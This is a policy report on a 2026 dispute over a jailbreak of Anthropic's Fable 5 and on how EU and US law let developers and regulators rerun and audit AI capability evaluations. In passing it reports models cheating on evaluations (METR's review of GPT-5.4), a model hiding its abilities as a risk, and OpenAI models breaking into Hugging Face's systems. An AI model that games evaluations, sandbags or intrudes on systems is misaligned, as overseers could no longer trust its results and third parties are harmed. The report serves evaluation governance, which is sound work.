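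On 11 June Amazon told officials that its researchers had jailbroken Fable 5, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The next day the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

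That evening, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the order gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. The company said it had also seen a report that it believed lay behind the order, and a demonstration that found a few minor, already known software flaws. It argued that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It also warned that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would essentially prevent developers from releasing new models.

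Anthropic later published more detailed comparisons. Amazon's researchers had used Fable 5 to identify several flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration.

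The comparison is good evidence that Amazon's demonstration gave attackers nothing new, though Anthropic ran it itself. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to it. But the comparison is weaker evidence about the jailbreak as a whole, which may unlock more than Amazon demonstrated. Testing Anthropic's broader claim, that the jailbreak exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, would require a wider search than repeating Amazon's examples on other models.

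Accounts of the government's reasons differ. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the order that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, emphasised the jailbreak. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports his account that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. Sacks disputed that the jailbreak was minor, saying it let people operate a cyberweapon.

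Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited an unnamed source who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

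Anthropic's comparison with other models is a strong reply to the fear that people would use this jailbreak to find simple flaws, but a poor one to the fear that a foreign intelligence service would get hold of the full abilities of Mythos, which no rival matched. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. Both comparisons could be correct, because Anthropic was comparing what the models had produced in one demonstration, while the official was comparing their overall abilities. *Restricting the Model* similarly treats the episode as a disagreement about how to measure what the jailbreak added and what to compare it with.

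The two sides negotiated for more than two weeks. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected partners but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy officials. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so restoring it first makes sense if the government cared most about who could use the model.

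For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a separate AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. Anthropic says it stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming work. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Because that judgment included the old safeguards, it doesn't explain why the government changed its mind.

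The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Lutnick referred to an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls. Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July.

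The dispute was about safeguards as well as capability, and it ended through negotiation and a change to a safeguard. No retest refuted Amazon's result. Anthropic accepted that the jailbreak had worked but disputed how much it mattered.

### What happens when every developer argues from marginal uplift

After the controls ended, Anthropic proposed a scale that rates jailbreaks on four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools (its marginal uplift), how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily attackers can use it, and how easily they can find it. A jailbreak that scores zero on marginal uplift gets the lowest rating without further assessment. *Restricting the Model* notes that an existing tool counts as a match only if it produces an equivalent result in a reasonable time, with an equivalent scaffold and no extra expert help. Without these conditions,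 a developer could claim that an old model was just as good even if an expert had done most of the work.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have been rated severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same discovery today would score zero, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

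Comparisons like this can prevent pointless bans. Suppose five companies sell models that each score 38%, and the best tool other than these models scores 12%. If one of the five models were banned, its company would lose its customers but the public would gain almost no protection, because attackers could use the other four.

But all five companies could truthfully make this argument, because each model adds no marginal uplift while the other four remain on sale. A regulator who considered the models one at a time would therefore never find a reason to act, even though withdrawing all five would reduce what attackers could achieve from 38% to 12%.

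The same thing can happen gradually. Suppose the best available model scores 12%, each new release scores four points more than the last, and the regulator acts only when a release adds at least ten points. No release would qualify, but the fifth would score 32% and cross the 30% threshold. The rule would also favour companies that wait, because the first company to make a large jump would face restrictions, but if its model stayed on sale, competitors could match it without triggering the rule.

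Freezing the comparison at a fixed date would stop this drift, but a regulator using the tools of early December 2021 as the baseline would still treat a model's discovery of Log4Shell as an emergency. Whether a smaller uplift means less danger depends on why the comparison has changed. A model that finds a flaw does less harm when defenders can easily find and fix it themselves. But if several companies sell equally dangerous models, each model's uplift falls while the danger to the public does not.

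Marginal uplift is therefore more useful for choosing a response than for deciding whether a capability is present. Restricting a model may work if no other model has the capability, but if five have it, the regulator may need a rule that covers all of them, or may do more good by helping likely victims improve their defences. CNAS recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce reported jailbreaks and test them on models from across the industry. Such tests could have independently checked Anthropic's comparison and shown the government whether other companies' models had the same problem.

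In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system for jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the system will also consider capability gains. A shared rating would help companies and governments compare jailbreaks, but a regulator would still have to decide what to do when five models receive the same low score because each is as dangerous as the others.

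## What current law allows each side to rerun and challenge

The EU's rules on AI models do not give a developer the right to make a regulator repeat a test. The US government has kept its framework for testing advanced models secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it contains such a right.

A developer can always test its own model again, but it needs the regulator's tasks, scaffold and transcripts for a faithful rerun or an evidence audit. The law determines whether and when the developer gets them. It also determines how much access the regulator has to the model, who makes the decision, and whether a court can reverse it.

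### How the European Commission can test a model

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces these rules through its AI Office. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after developers had to start complying, according to its *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure for tests and fines. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

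*Article 92* of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Office can also evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying with the Act, if the information the Office has gathered is not enough. In either case, it must first consult a board of EU member states.

Under the 2026 regulation, the Commission can ask for the source code, the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system while the model is running. It may get the same access as the developer's employees, and it can set minimum connection speeds, because a tester with a slow connection might not finish many long runs. A developer that fails to provide access risks a fine. If the developer in the story had reported 12%, it could not have stopped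 the Commission from running a stronger retest.

Each request for access must state its purpose and reasons, and the access must suit that purpose. But neither Article 92 nor the regulation limits how many tests the Commission may run or requires it to declare the number in advance. Repeated testing makes a false positive more likely, so a developer facing a single positive result would want to know how many other tests the Commission had run, but no rule guarantees that the developer will be told.

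The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's use of the model, as far as this is necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the test. This power is reasonable, because a developer that could read the prompts might train its next model on them or adjust its safeguards to fit. But without logs, the developer also loses its own copy of the transcripts. The Commission may then hold the only full record of the 38 successes, and the regulation doesn't specify which parts of a test it must record or how long it must keep the records.

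The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the test. In judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership or staff, and any contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object that an expert fails the Act's criteria, which cover expertise as well as independence. The Commission may then end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails them. This would help a developer whose competitor had recently employed the expert, but not one whose complaint was that an independent expert had used a faulty answer key.

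### Fines and other measures carry different rights

How much the developer can find out depends on what the European Commission wants to do with its finding. *Article 93* lets the Commission request safeguards when an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. Where necessary, the Commission can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores any of these requests can be fined.

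*Article 101*, as published by the European Commission, allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To impose one, the Commission must find that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. A dangerous capability is not in itself a breach, so a score of 38% would not be enough for a fine. The Commission would also need to show, for example, that the developer had failed to assess or reduce the risk.

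| Commission's action | Minimum time to respond | Access to the Commission's file under these rules |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model | 10 working days, or afterwards if urgent | None specified |
| Urgent interim order | May come after the order | None specified |
| Fine | 21 days | On request, after the preliminary findings |

The 10-day rule comes from general product law. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's text of *Article 94* gives AI developers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019). If the Commission wanted to withdraw the model in the story, it would have to state the exact grounds, tell the developer how to appeal, and normally hear the developer's side first. The developer could submit its own retest or argue that some of the 38 successes were false. The Commission would have to hear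 the developer's case but would not have to rerun the exercises.

It is unclear how much evidence the "exact grounds" must include. The developer would learn very little from being told only that the model scored 38%, but a description of the tasks, scaffold and budget might be enough for an approximate rerun. The developer could reasonably argue that it cannot respond properly without those details. However, Article 18 does not mention transcripts or test files, so a court might have to settle the question.

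In an urgent case, the Commission can act first and hear the developer as soon as possible afterwards. A prompt review then follows. The 2026 regulation also allows interim orders before the Commission opens proceedings for a fine. These orders can keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence shows, at first sight, a breach of the Act. The regulation sets no maximum length for such an order.

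Two weeks could be too long to wait if a model can break into hospital networks and is about to be released. But if the finding that it can do so came from a leaked answer, the developer would lose sales until someone discovered the mistake. A quick review helps only if the developer can see enough of the evidence to find the leak.

### What a developer can see when it faces a fine

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply in writing and submit evidence. Its reply can run to 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each, or roughly 40,000 words. The 38 successful transcripts could be far longer, but the developer can attach them as annexes, which don't count towards the limit if they serve purely as evidence and are proportionate in length.

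The developer can ask to see the Commission's file only after receiving the preliminary findings. It gets every document mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts removed. A few outside lawyers, economists and technical experts working for the developer can normally see the whole file without redactions. They must sign terms of disclosure and can't show the documents to anyone who hasn't signed.

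This is the closest the EU rules come to a right to an evidence audit. An outside expert could read the transcripts, compare them with the intended solutions, and report that nine of the 38 successes were false. But the expert couldn't show the unredacted transcripts to the developer's engineers, who may know best whether a suspicious answer came from the training data. Within a week of getting access, the expert can ask the Commission to release a non-confidential version or admit more experts, but the Commission grants such requests only in exceptional cases.

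The developer may also be denied some of the most useful evidence. The right of access doesn't cover internal documents of the Commission or its scientific panel, and the regulation doesn't specify whether transcripts of the Commission's own tests count as internal. For example, the Commission might run 20 tests and find the capability in only one. The developer should get the transcripts of that test if the preliminary findings mention them. But if the findings don't mention the other 19 tests, the Commission could try to withhold those records as internal, and the developer would be unable to tell whether the positive result was luck.

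Time is also a problem, because the 21 days include weekends and so contain only about 15 working days. Under the EU's Code of Practice for these models, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. A developer that waited for the preliminary findings before planning a retest would therefore have less than the recommended time. In a case about a withdrawal, it might have only half that time. The Commission can set a longer deadline or extend one when a developer gives good reasons, and the need for a proper retest seems a strong reason.

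These rules give a developer a clearer right to see the evidence when the Commission seeks to fine it than when the Commission seeks to have its model withdrawn from the market. This is because fines are punishments, which usually come with more legal protection. But a withdrawal can cost more than a fine. If a company earns a fifth of its worldwide revenue from one model's European customers, a two-month withdrawal would cost it about 3.3% of its annual revenue, slightly more than the largest percentage fine.

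A developer facing a withdrawal may still have a right to the file under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives everyone access to their own file, subject to legitimate confidentiality. The 2026 regulation refers to this right in its introduction. The developer could argue that the Charter applies to withdrawals as well as fines, but it would have to do so without the detailed procedure that exists for fines, and probably in a hurry.

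The EU has given companies broader rights in disputes over products built on AI models. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July. It left Articles 92 to 94 unchanged but added procedures for certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly. Before finding that one of these systems breaks the rules, the AI Office must send the company its preliminary findings and explain what measures it is considering. The company can then see the file, whether or not the AI Office plans a fine. A developer could therefore have a clearer right to see the evidence in a dispute over its chatbot than in a dispute over withdrawing the underlying model.

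### Who decides, and how finally

The Commission tests the model, weighs the developer's reply and makes the decision. No independent body examines the evidence during this process. A developer that disagrees with the decision can go to court. Under *Recital 169*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the Court of Justice of the European Union can review every Commission decision under the Act.

The court has unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. Its review of other decisions is narrower, and EU judges usually accept the Commission's view on complex technical questions unless it made a clear error. Evidence that the model copied its answers from a test file might show such an error, but a weaker retest that scored 12% almost certainly would not. Under the EU's treaties, a company normally has two months to sue, and the Commission's decision stays in force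 in the meantime unless the court suspends it.

The Commission can revisit a question much more easily than the developer can. It can reopen a case it closed without a fine if the decision rested on incorrect or incomplete information, or if the systemic risks have changed significantly. The regulation presents these as examples, so the Commission may have other grounds. It could also start a new evaluation under Article 92 without reopening the old case. A five-year time limit applies to fines, but each new step in the investigation restarts it, up to a total of ten years plus any time spent in court.

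This power suits findings of absence because a new public scaffold could raise the model's score from 12% to 38% a year after the Commission closed the case. The developer can fairly complain about the uncertainty, but it can make a surprise less likely by testing thoroughly at the start.

### Asking the Commission to reconsider a designation

The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, which brings stricter duties without taking the model off the market. *Article 52* lets a developer contest this status. If a model qualifies automatically, for example because of the computing power used to train it, the developer can argue that the model is an exception. The developer then has to demonstrate that the model does not pose systemic risks, which is harder than showing that it does.

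If the Commission made the designation itself, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". The Commission must consider the request but may decline to reassess. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

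Requiring new reasons makes sense when a developer keeps submitting weaker retests, since the Commission would learn very little from each one. It makes less sense for an evidence audit. Suppose the designation relied on the regulator's 38%, and three months later the developer discovers that nine of the successes were false. Although the discovery is new, the Commission could argue that the reason had not "arisen since" its decision because the cheating happened before the designation. Article 52 doesn't settle the point.

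After three months, the developer would also have missed the usual court deadline but still be too early for a reassessment. It would have to persuade the Commission to correct the mistake voluntarily, or wait. Six months is a long time for a leading model. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after announcing that it could no longer rule out Critical capabilities. A developer might win its reassessment only after customers had moved to a newer model.

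### The elicitation standard in the Code of Practice

EU law sets out fairly detailed expectations for how developers test their own models. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant developers have signed the Code of Practice. The Commission must consider their commitments under the Code when it sets a fine.

Signatories promise valid, reproducible tests with elicitation that is at least state of the art. This may require adjusting the token budget, scaffold and tools, and training the model further. The elicitation must at least match what relevant attackers could manage and how people are likely to use the model. Signatories must also reduce the risk that the model hides its abilities.

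This is close to an elicitation set. If the developer in the story was worried about criminal groups, and such groups could easily use a better scaffold, its 12% result would fall short of the Code even if it recorded the score accurately. The AI Office could reject the negative finding without running its own test. The Code also makes it hard for a developer to answer a positive finding with a weaker retest, because the retest would fall below the standard the developer had promised to meet.

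But the Code binds the developers who sign it and sets no equivalent standard for the Commission. It also sets a minimum level of elicitation but no maximum. If the Commission reached 38% by spending $2 million on specialist retraining, the developer could point out that the Code refers to relevant attackers and that amateurs don't have that much money. The Commission could reply that "at least" matching those attackers allows testers to do more, and the two sides would again be arguing about which attackers are relevant.

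The Code lets the AI Office check the developer's evidence. Developers must report all relevant results, explain how they drew out and scored the model's performance, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Suppose 30 of the developer's 100 runs ended because the token budget ran out. Five complete transcripts chosen at random would include at least one of those runs about 84% of the time. Such a small sample wouldn't show how common the problem was, but the AI Office could then ask for a larger one. Developers have no equivalent right to random transcripts from the Commission's tests.

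Signatories must normally also bring in independent evaluators and give them enough time and computing power for repeated runs. The developer may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of these tests unless the evaluators agree. As with the Commission's own tests, this protects the tasks, but the developer must rely on the tester's records. The evaluators control the publication of their findings, though existing confidentiality agreements still apply and, as METR's experience shows, can restrict what readers see.

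A negative finding under the Code also goes out of date. Developers must update their reports if new tools, larger token budgets or better evaluation methods seriously undermine their conclusions. They must normally update reports on their most capable models at least every six months, even without such changes. The developer is therefore responsible for retesting its own claim that a capability is absent. This is reasonable because it knows the model best and has the most computing power for testing it.

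### The American order and the secret framework

The United States has relied on a much less formal system. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provided for a classified benchmark of hacking ability and for the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to designate models. It let developers decide whether to give the government access.

This freedom gives American developers some bargaining power. A company could agree to a test on condition that it receives the transcripts, which it could not demand from the European Commission. But refusing may not be realistic. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the arrangement as a de facto licensing system, and the Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that the government can force a model offline by other means. The NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part, according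 to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

The government finished its testing framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. It was still secret when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and in mid-October, when Conner wrote that it was unclear even which models it covered.

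Parts of a hacking benchmark have to be secret. If the tasks contain unpatched flaws in real software, publishing them would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass or fail. But a government can still publish its threshold, scoring rules and appeal steps. Without these, a developer may not know how the government reached its result or what evidence could change it.

Suppose the NSA finds that the model in the story meets its threshold. Without the tasks and transcripts, the developer can't repeat or audit the test. It could run its own hacking exercises and find that the model scores 12%, but the NSA could answer that it used different exercises or better elicitation, which the developer could not check. A few developers may have staff with security clearances and access to more of this information. Outsiders cannot tell how much the government shares with those developers.

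Secrecy can just as easily hide a mistake in the developer's favour. If the classified test used a small token budget or a poor scaffold, the government might clear a dangerous model, and independent researchers could not point out the flaw. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), an October paper on strengthening the order, argues against accepting high-stakes AI outputs on faith in institutions, without verifiable evidence. The public would have to take a classified finding on much the same kind of faith.

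Conner also asked whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, a developer that disagreed with the NSA could be unable to get a second opinion from a body such as Britain's AI Security Institute. A second government might also find a capability that the first had missed.

Outsiders have sued to obtain the framework. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported a lawsuit against federal agencies on 3 September and criticism of the framework from Protect Democracy, an American advocacy group. Publishing the framework would at least show whether developers have any right to a retest.

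A developer could also struggle to challenge a finding in court. American executive orders usually state that they create no rights enforceable against the government. A company can normally ask a judge to overturn a federal agency's final decision if it was arbitrary, but a classified test result might not count as a final decision until the government acts on it. If the government acts through export controls, as it did with Fable 5, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 excludes most of the usual grounds for review. The developer might still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, but a judge could rule on either argument without deciding whether the 38 successes were real.

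### Anthropic's draft bill

A draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, would give judges a much larger role. According to a report by The Next Web that month, the draft would let the government block a model only if it first showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In the EU, the Commission can withdraw a model without going to court, and the developer then has to sue to challenge the decision.

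This would protect developers well against false positives, because a judge would hear the evidence before the model came off the market, and the developer would presumably have a chance to question it. But even a valid finding might not be enough to remove the model, because 38 successes on practice computers would not show that a catastrophe was imminent. The government might not have evidence of that until an attack was under way.

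The draft would not require evaluators to hold a licence, so a court could face competing results from testers of very different quality. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

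## How rights to rerun evaluations could be designed

Lawmakers could give developers and regulators clearer rights to rerun evaluations in at least three ways. They could let either side retest whenever it likes and treat the latest result as correct. They could make the regulator's result final. Or they could make each side's rights depend on whether it is contesting a finding that a capability is present or absent.

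### Three designs and their mistakes

A rule that the latest result prevails would favor whoever tests last. A developer facing a true positive finding could respond with a test so crude that it would rarely detect the capability. The regulator could then keep testing until a test did detect it, and the dispute would continue until one side ran out of money.

Equal rights to rerun an evaluation work better if both sides may only repeat the original test. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that independent evaluators rerun 2% of submitted results from the original test files. If a new result falls outside the reported margin of error, the evaluators flag it, and a governance body uses the recorded evidence to settle any disagreement. The same rules can apply to higher and lower scores because the method hasn't changed. But this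 system would not have corrected the developer's negative finding in the story, because a faithful rerun would have produced about 12% again.

A public database can keep conflicting results without choosing between them. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which describes a shared repository of test results, gives the example of developers who complain that a leaderboard tested their agent with outdated software. The maintainers keep the original record, mark it as disputed and invite the developers to add a new one. A regulator can't leave a result in dispute, because it has to decide whether a company may sell its model.

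Making the regulator's result final would be quicker than allowing reruns, but a false positive caused by a leaked answer would then keep a harmless model off the market until the regulator chose to correct it. A bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 leans towards finality. According to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, it would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems that it considers capable of "catastrophic harm".

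To compare the designs, suppose a regulator tests 100 models, of which 20 have a dangerous capability. Its test detects the capability in 40% of the models that have it. Because nobody has audited the successes, the test also wrongly finds the capability in 20% of the models that lack it. The result is 8 true positives and 16 false positives. The table shows what might happen next.

| Design | Capable models missed, out of 20 | Other models wrongly flagged, out of 80 |
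|---|---|---|
| Latest result prevails, and developers test last | 19 | 0 |
| Regulator's result is final | 12 | 16 |
| Different rights: audit of positive findings only | 12 | 2 |
| Different rights: audit, plus stronger retests of negative findings | 4 | 3 |

In the top row, developers use a crude test that detects only 10% of real capabilities and never gives a false positive. In the bottom two rows, an audit removes 90% of the false findings and 5% of the true ones. The stronger retest finds 70% of the capabilities the first test missed.

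These numbers are illustrative, and they make the last design look slightly better than it should because that design includes an extra round of testing. A careful regulator could also audit its own successes without giving developers any rights, as the AI Security Institute does. Rights matter when the regulator is less careful, because without them a developer can't make it check.

Published proposals contain many parts of the third design. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors verify AI companies' safety claims. A company could correct factual errors, supply missing evidence and respond to preliminary conclusions, with arbitration if the two sides still disagreed. Their proposal does not set separate rights for claims that a capability is present and claims that it is absent. That division and the deadlines, test counts and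 prices below are original to this report.

### When the regulator finds that a capability is present

If the regulator announces that the model solved 38 of the 100 exercises, it would have five working days to give the developer the evidence. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) usefully lists what a test report should contain, including the claim, the exact system tested, the budget, the elicitation methods, and how the testers checked for cheating and leaked answers. The regulator should add the transcripts, the intended solutions, and a count of every test it ran, including the ones that found nothing.

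An auditor independent of both sides would then examine the 38 successes. The auditor should write down what counts as cheating before reading them and apply the same rule to all 38, so that the developer can't invent a new objection for each. The regulator could ask the auditor to look for genuine solutions among the 62 recorded failures.

If the finding survived the audit, the developer could ask for a faithful rerun. The rules would have to fix the number of reruns in advance. Suppose the model's true success rate is 33%, above a threshold of 30%, so the capability is present. If the result of each exercise is independent, a run of 100 exercises will still score below 30% about 23% of the time. A developer who could repeat the evaluation until one run scored below the threshold would have a 73% chance of overturning the true finding within five runs. If the rules instead require exactly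 three runs and combine the results, that chance falls to about 12%.

The rules must also specify whether the regulator's original result counts in the total. If the model solved 84 of 300 exercises in the rerun, its score would be 28%, but adding the original 38 out of 100 would raise it to 30.5%. The developer could fairly object that the original result started the dispute only because it was high. Counting only the rerun discards some information but avoids this bias.

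A rerun is much less useful when a single genuine break-in meets the threshold, because later failed attempts don't undo it. The developer then has to rely on the audit.

The developer could ask for new exercises if it has reason to suspect that the model had seen the old ones. It might show that the exercises were public before training ended, or that the model can reproduce their details before solving them, a test OpenAI recommends. Brundage and colleagues suggest planting distinctive dummy data in test sets so that testers can check whether a model trained on them. People working for neither side would write the new exercises and check that they were as difficult as the old ones.

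A separate hearing would deal with relevance. There, the developer could argue that realistic attackers would lack the resources to use the regulator's methods, or that other available tools are just as good. Keeping the hearing separate from the audit would stop either side from using a weak argument about attackers to cast doubt on a sound score.

| What the developer shows | Effect |
|---|---|
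| The audit leaves fewer than 30 valid successes | The regulator withdraws the finding |
| The combined faithful rerun scores below 30% | The regulator withdraws the finding |
| The model scores below 30% on new exercises of equal difficulty | The regulator withdraws the finding |
| The relevant attackers could not use the regulator's method | The finding no longer applies to those attackers |
| Other tools are equally good, or safeguards block the use | The finding stands, but the response may change |
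| The model scores 12% in a weaker retest | The finding stands |

The developer could still submit the 12% result at the relevance hearing as evidence of what a poorly equipped attacker might achieve.

When the regulator withdraws a finding, the model's status should become "not shown" rather than "absent", since refuting a positive finding doesn't prove a negative one. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), which discusses how people should be able to challenge decisions involving AI, recommends remedies that include corrections, written reasons and, when appropriate, making the injured party whole. For a developer, that would mean lifting the restrictions and publishing the correction as prominently as the original finding. Compensation is harder to justify if the regulator acted reasonably on the evidence it had, but a regulator that hid evidence of cheating should have to pay it.

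### When the developer finds that a capability is absent

If the developer had tested first and reported 12%, the regulator could run a stronger retest. Before starting, it would declare the elicitation set, the budget, the number of tests and the score that would count as positive. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering test plans in advance, so that testers can't choose their criteria after seeing the results.

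OpenAI thinks a test of what a model can do should use the strongest credible set-up, with the tools and budget a capable user would reasonably choose. It asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline test with Codex, its own coding agent, so that they don't rely only on an interface more basic than the one its customers have. A regulator could similarly require every developer to hand over the best scaffold it sells or uses internally.

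Testers sometimes discover a better method partway through an evaluation. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to choose their methods and adjust the scope as they learn more. That freedom conflicts with a fixed plan. The regulator could change its methods while working on practice exercises, if it recorded each change and froze the method before starting the exercises that counted.

Reviewers would check every success for cheating before it counted. OpenAI's playbook describes METR's test of GPT-5.4, in which the model's time horizon first appeared to be about 13 hours. After human reviewers rejected the successes that came from cheating, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Under a rule with an eight-hour threshold, only the unreviewed result would have produced a positive finding.

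A positive result would give the developer all the rights described above. If the score fell below the threshold, the negative finding would stand, and the regulator could not test again until that finding expired or new evidence appeared. The regulator would lose if it failed its one declared retest, if an auditor rejected successes it had counted, or if it could not repeat its result. Without these rules, developers might complain that the regulator can never lose, because it can treat every failure as a reason to try harder.

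Even with this protection, a test with a 2% false positive rate, run every six months, would have about an 11% chance of producing at least one false finding over three years. Confirming each positive result on new exercises with the same error rate would reduce that chance to about 0.2%.

### When findings expire

Developers may also object that no negative finding is ever final. That is true, but the rules can settle a finding for a known period under known conditions, which may be enough for a company planning a release.

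Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state the conditions they depend on, such as the model version, its safety settings and how people can use it. If any of these conditions changed materially, the finding would lapse or lose some of its standing until someone had reviewed it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) similarly recommends specifying in advance which changes require a new assessment.

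How long a finding remains valid should depend partly on how far the score was from the threshold. In the AI Security Institute's hypothetical example, each doubling of the token budget added about 5.4 percentage points. If the budget that attackers can afford doubles every six months, a model that scored 12% would take about 20 months to reach a 30% threshold, and one that scored 25% would take less than six. The first finding might reasonably remain valid for a year and the second for only three months.

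Some events should reopen a finding early. The regulator could retest if the developer retrains the model, if a new public scaffold raises the scores of similar models by at least 10 points, or if an outsider demonstrates a success that an audit confirms. It could also reopen the case if it discovers that the developer hid a higher score. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change in capability should trigger a new review, so lawmakers would have to choose a figure, such as 10 points, and revise it with experience.

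Outsiders may be reluctant to come forward. Uuk (2026) points out in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* that companies building products on somebody else's model risk losing access if they complain about it. Uuk recommends that the European Commission keep their identities confidential by default.

The developer could reopen a positive finding by producing new evidence of cheating, leaked answers or a scoring mistake. Evidence should count as new if the developer could not reasonably have discovered it before the decision, even if the cheating happened earlier. Retraining the model to remove the capability would also justify a new test of the retrained version. Another score of 12% with the same simple scaffold would not be grounds for reopening the finding.

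### Keeping the evidence and protecting the test

None of these rights helps if the model or the transcripts no longer exist. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes an investigation that METR and Redwood Research conducted at OpenAI's offices in July and August 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The investigators had six days and could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

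Until the time for challenges has passed, the developer should keep the exact version of any model that either side has tested. A neutral body could hold a digital fingerprint of the model file, which would reveal any later change without exposing the weights. The tester would keep the transcripts, scoring code and records of failed tests. This duty is especially important when the regulator has required the developer to switch off its own logging.

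A regulator might object that disclosing a test would spoil it, and some of the material may be too dangerous to release. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting selected people examine sensitive information at a controlled site. They compare this to the "clean teams" used in company mergers, whose members see confidential records but take no part in decisions where those records would create a conflict of interest.

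For the test in the story, the developer might nominate two technical experts to read the 38 successful transcripts in a secure room. The experts would not work on training or safeguards for the next year, and they could take out only notes the auditor had approved. Classified tests would need experts with security clearances. If the government refused to clear anybody acceptable to the developer, a cleared auditor could still check the successes and publish how many it confirmed.

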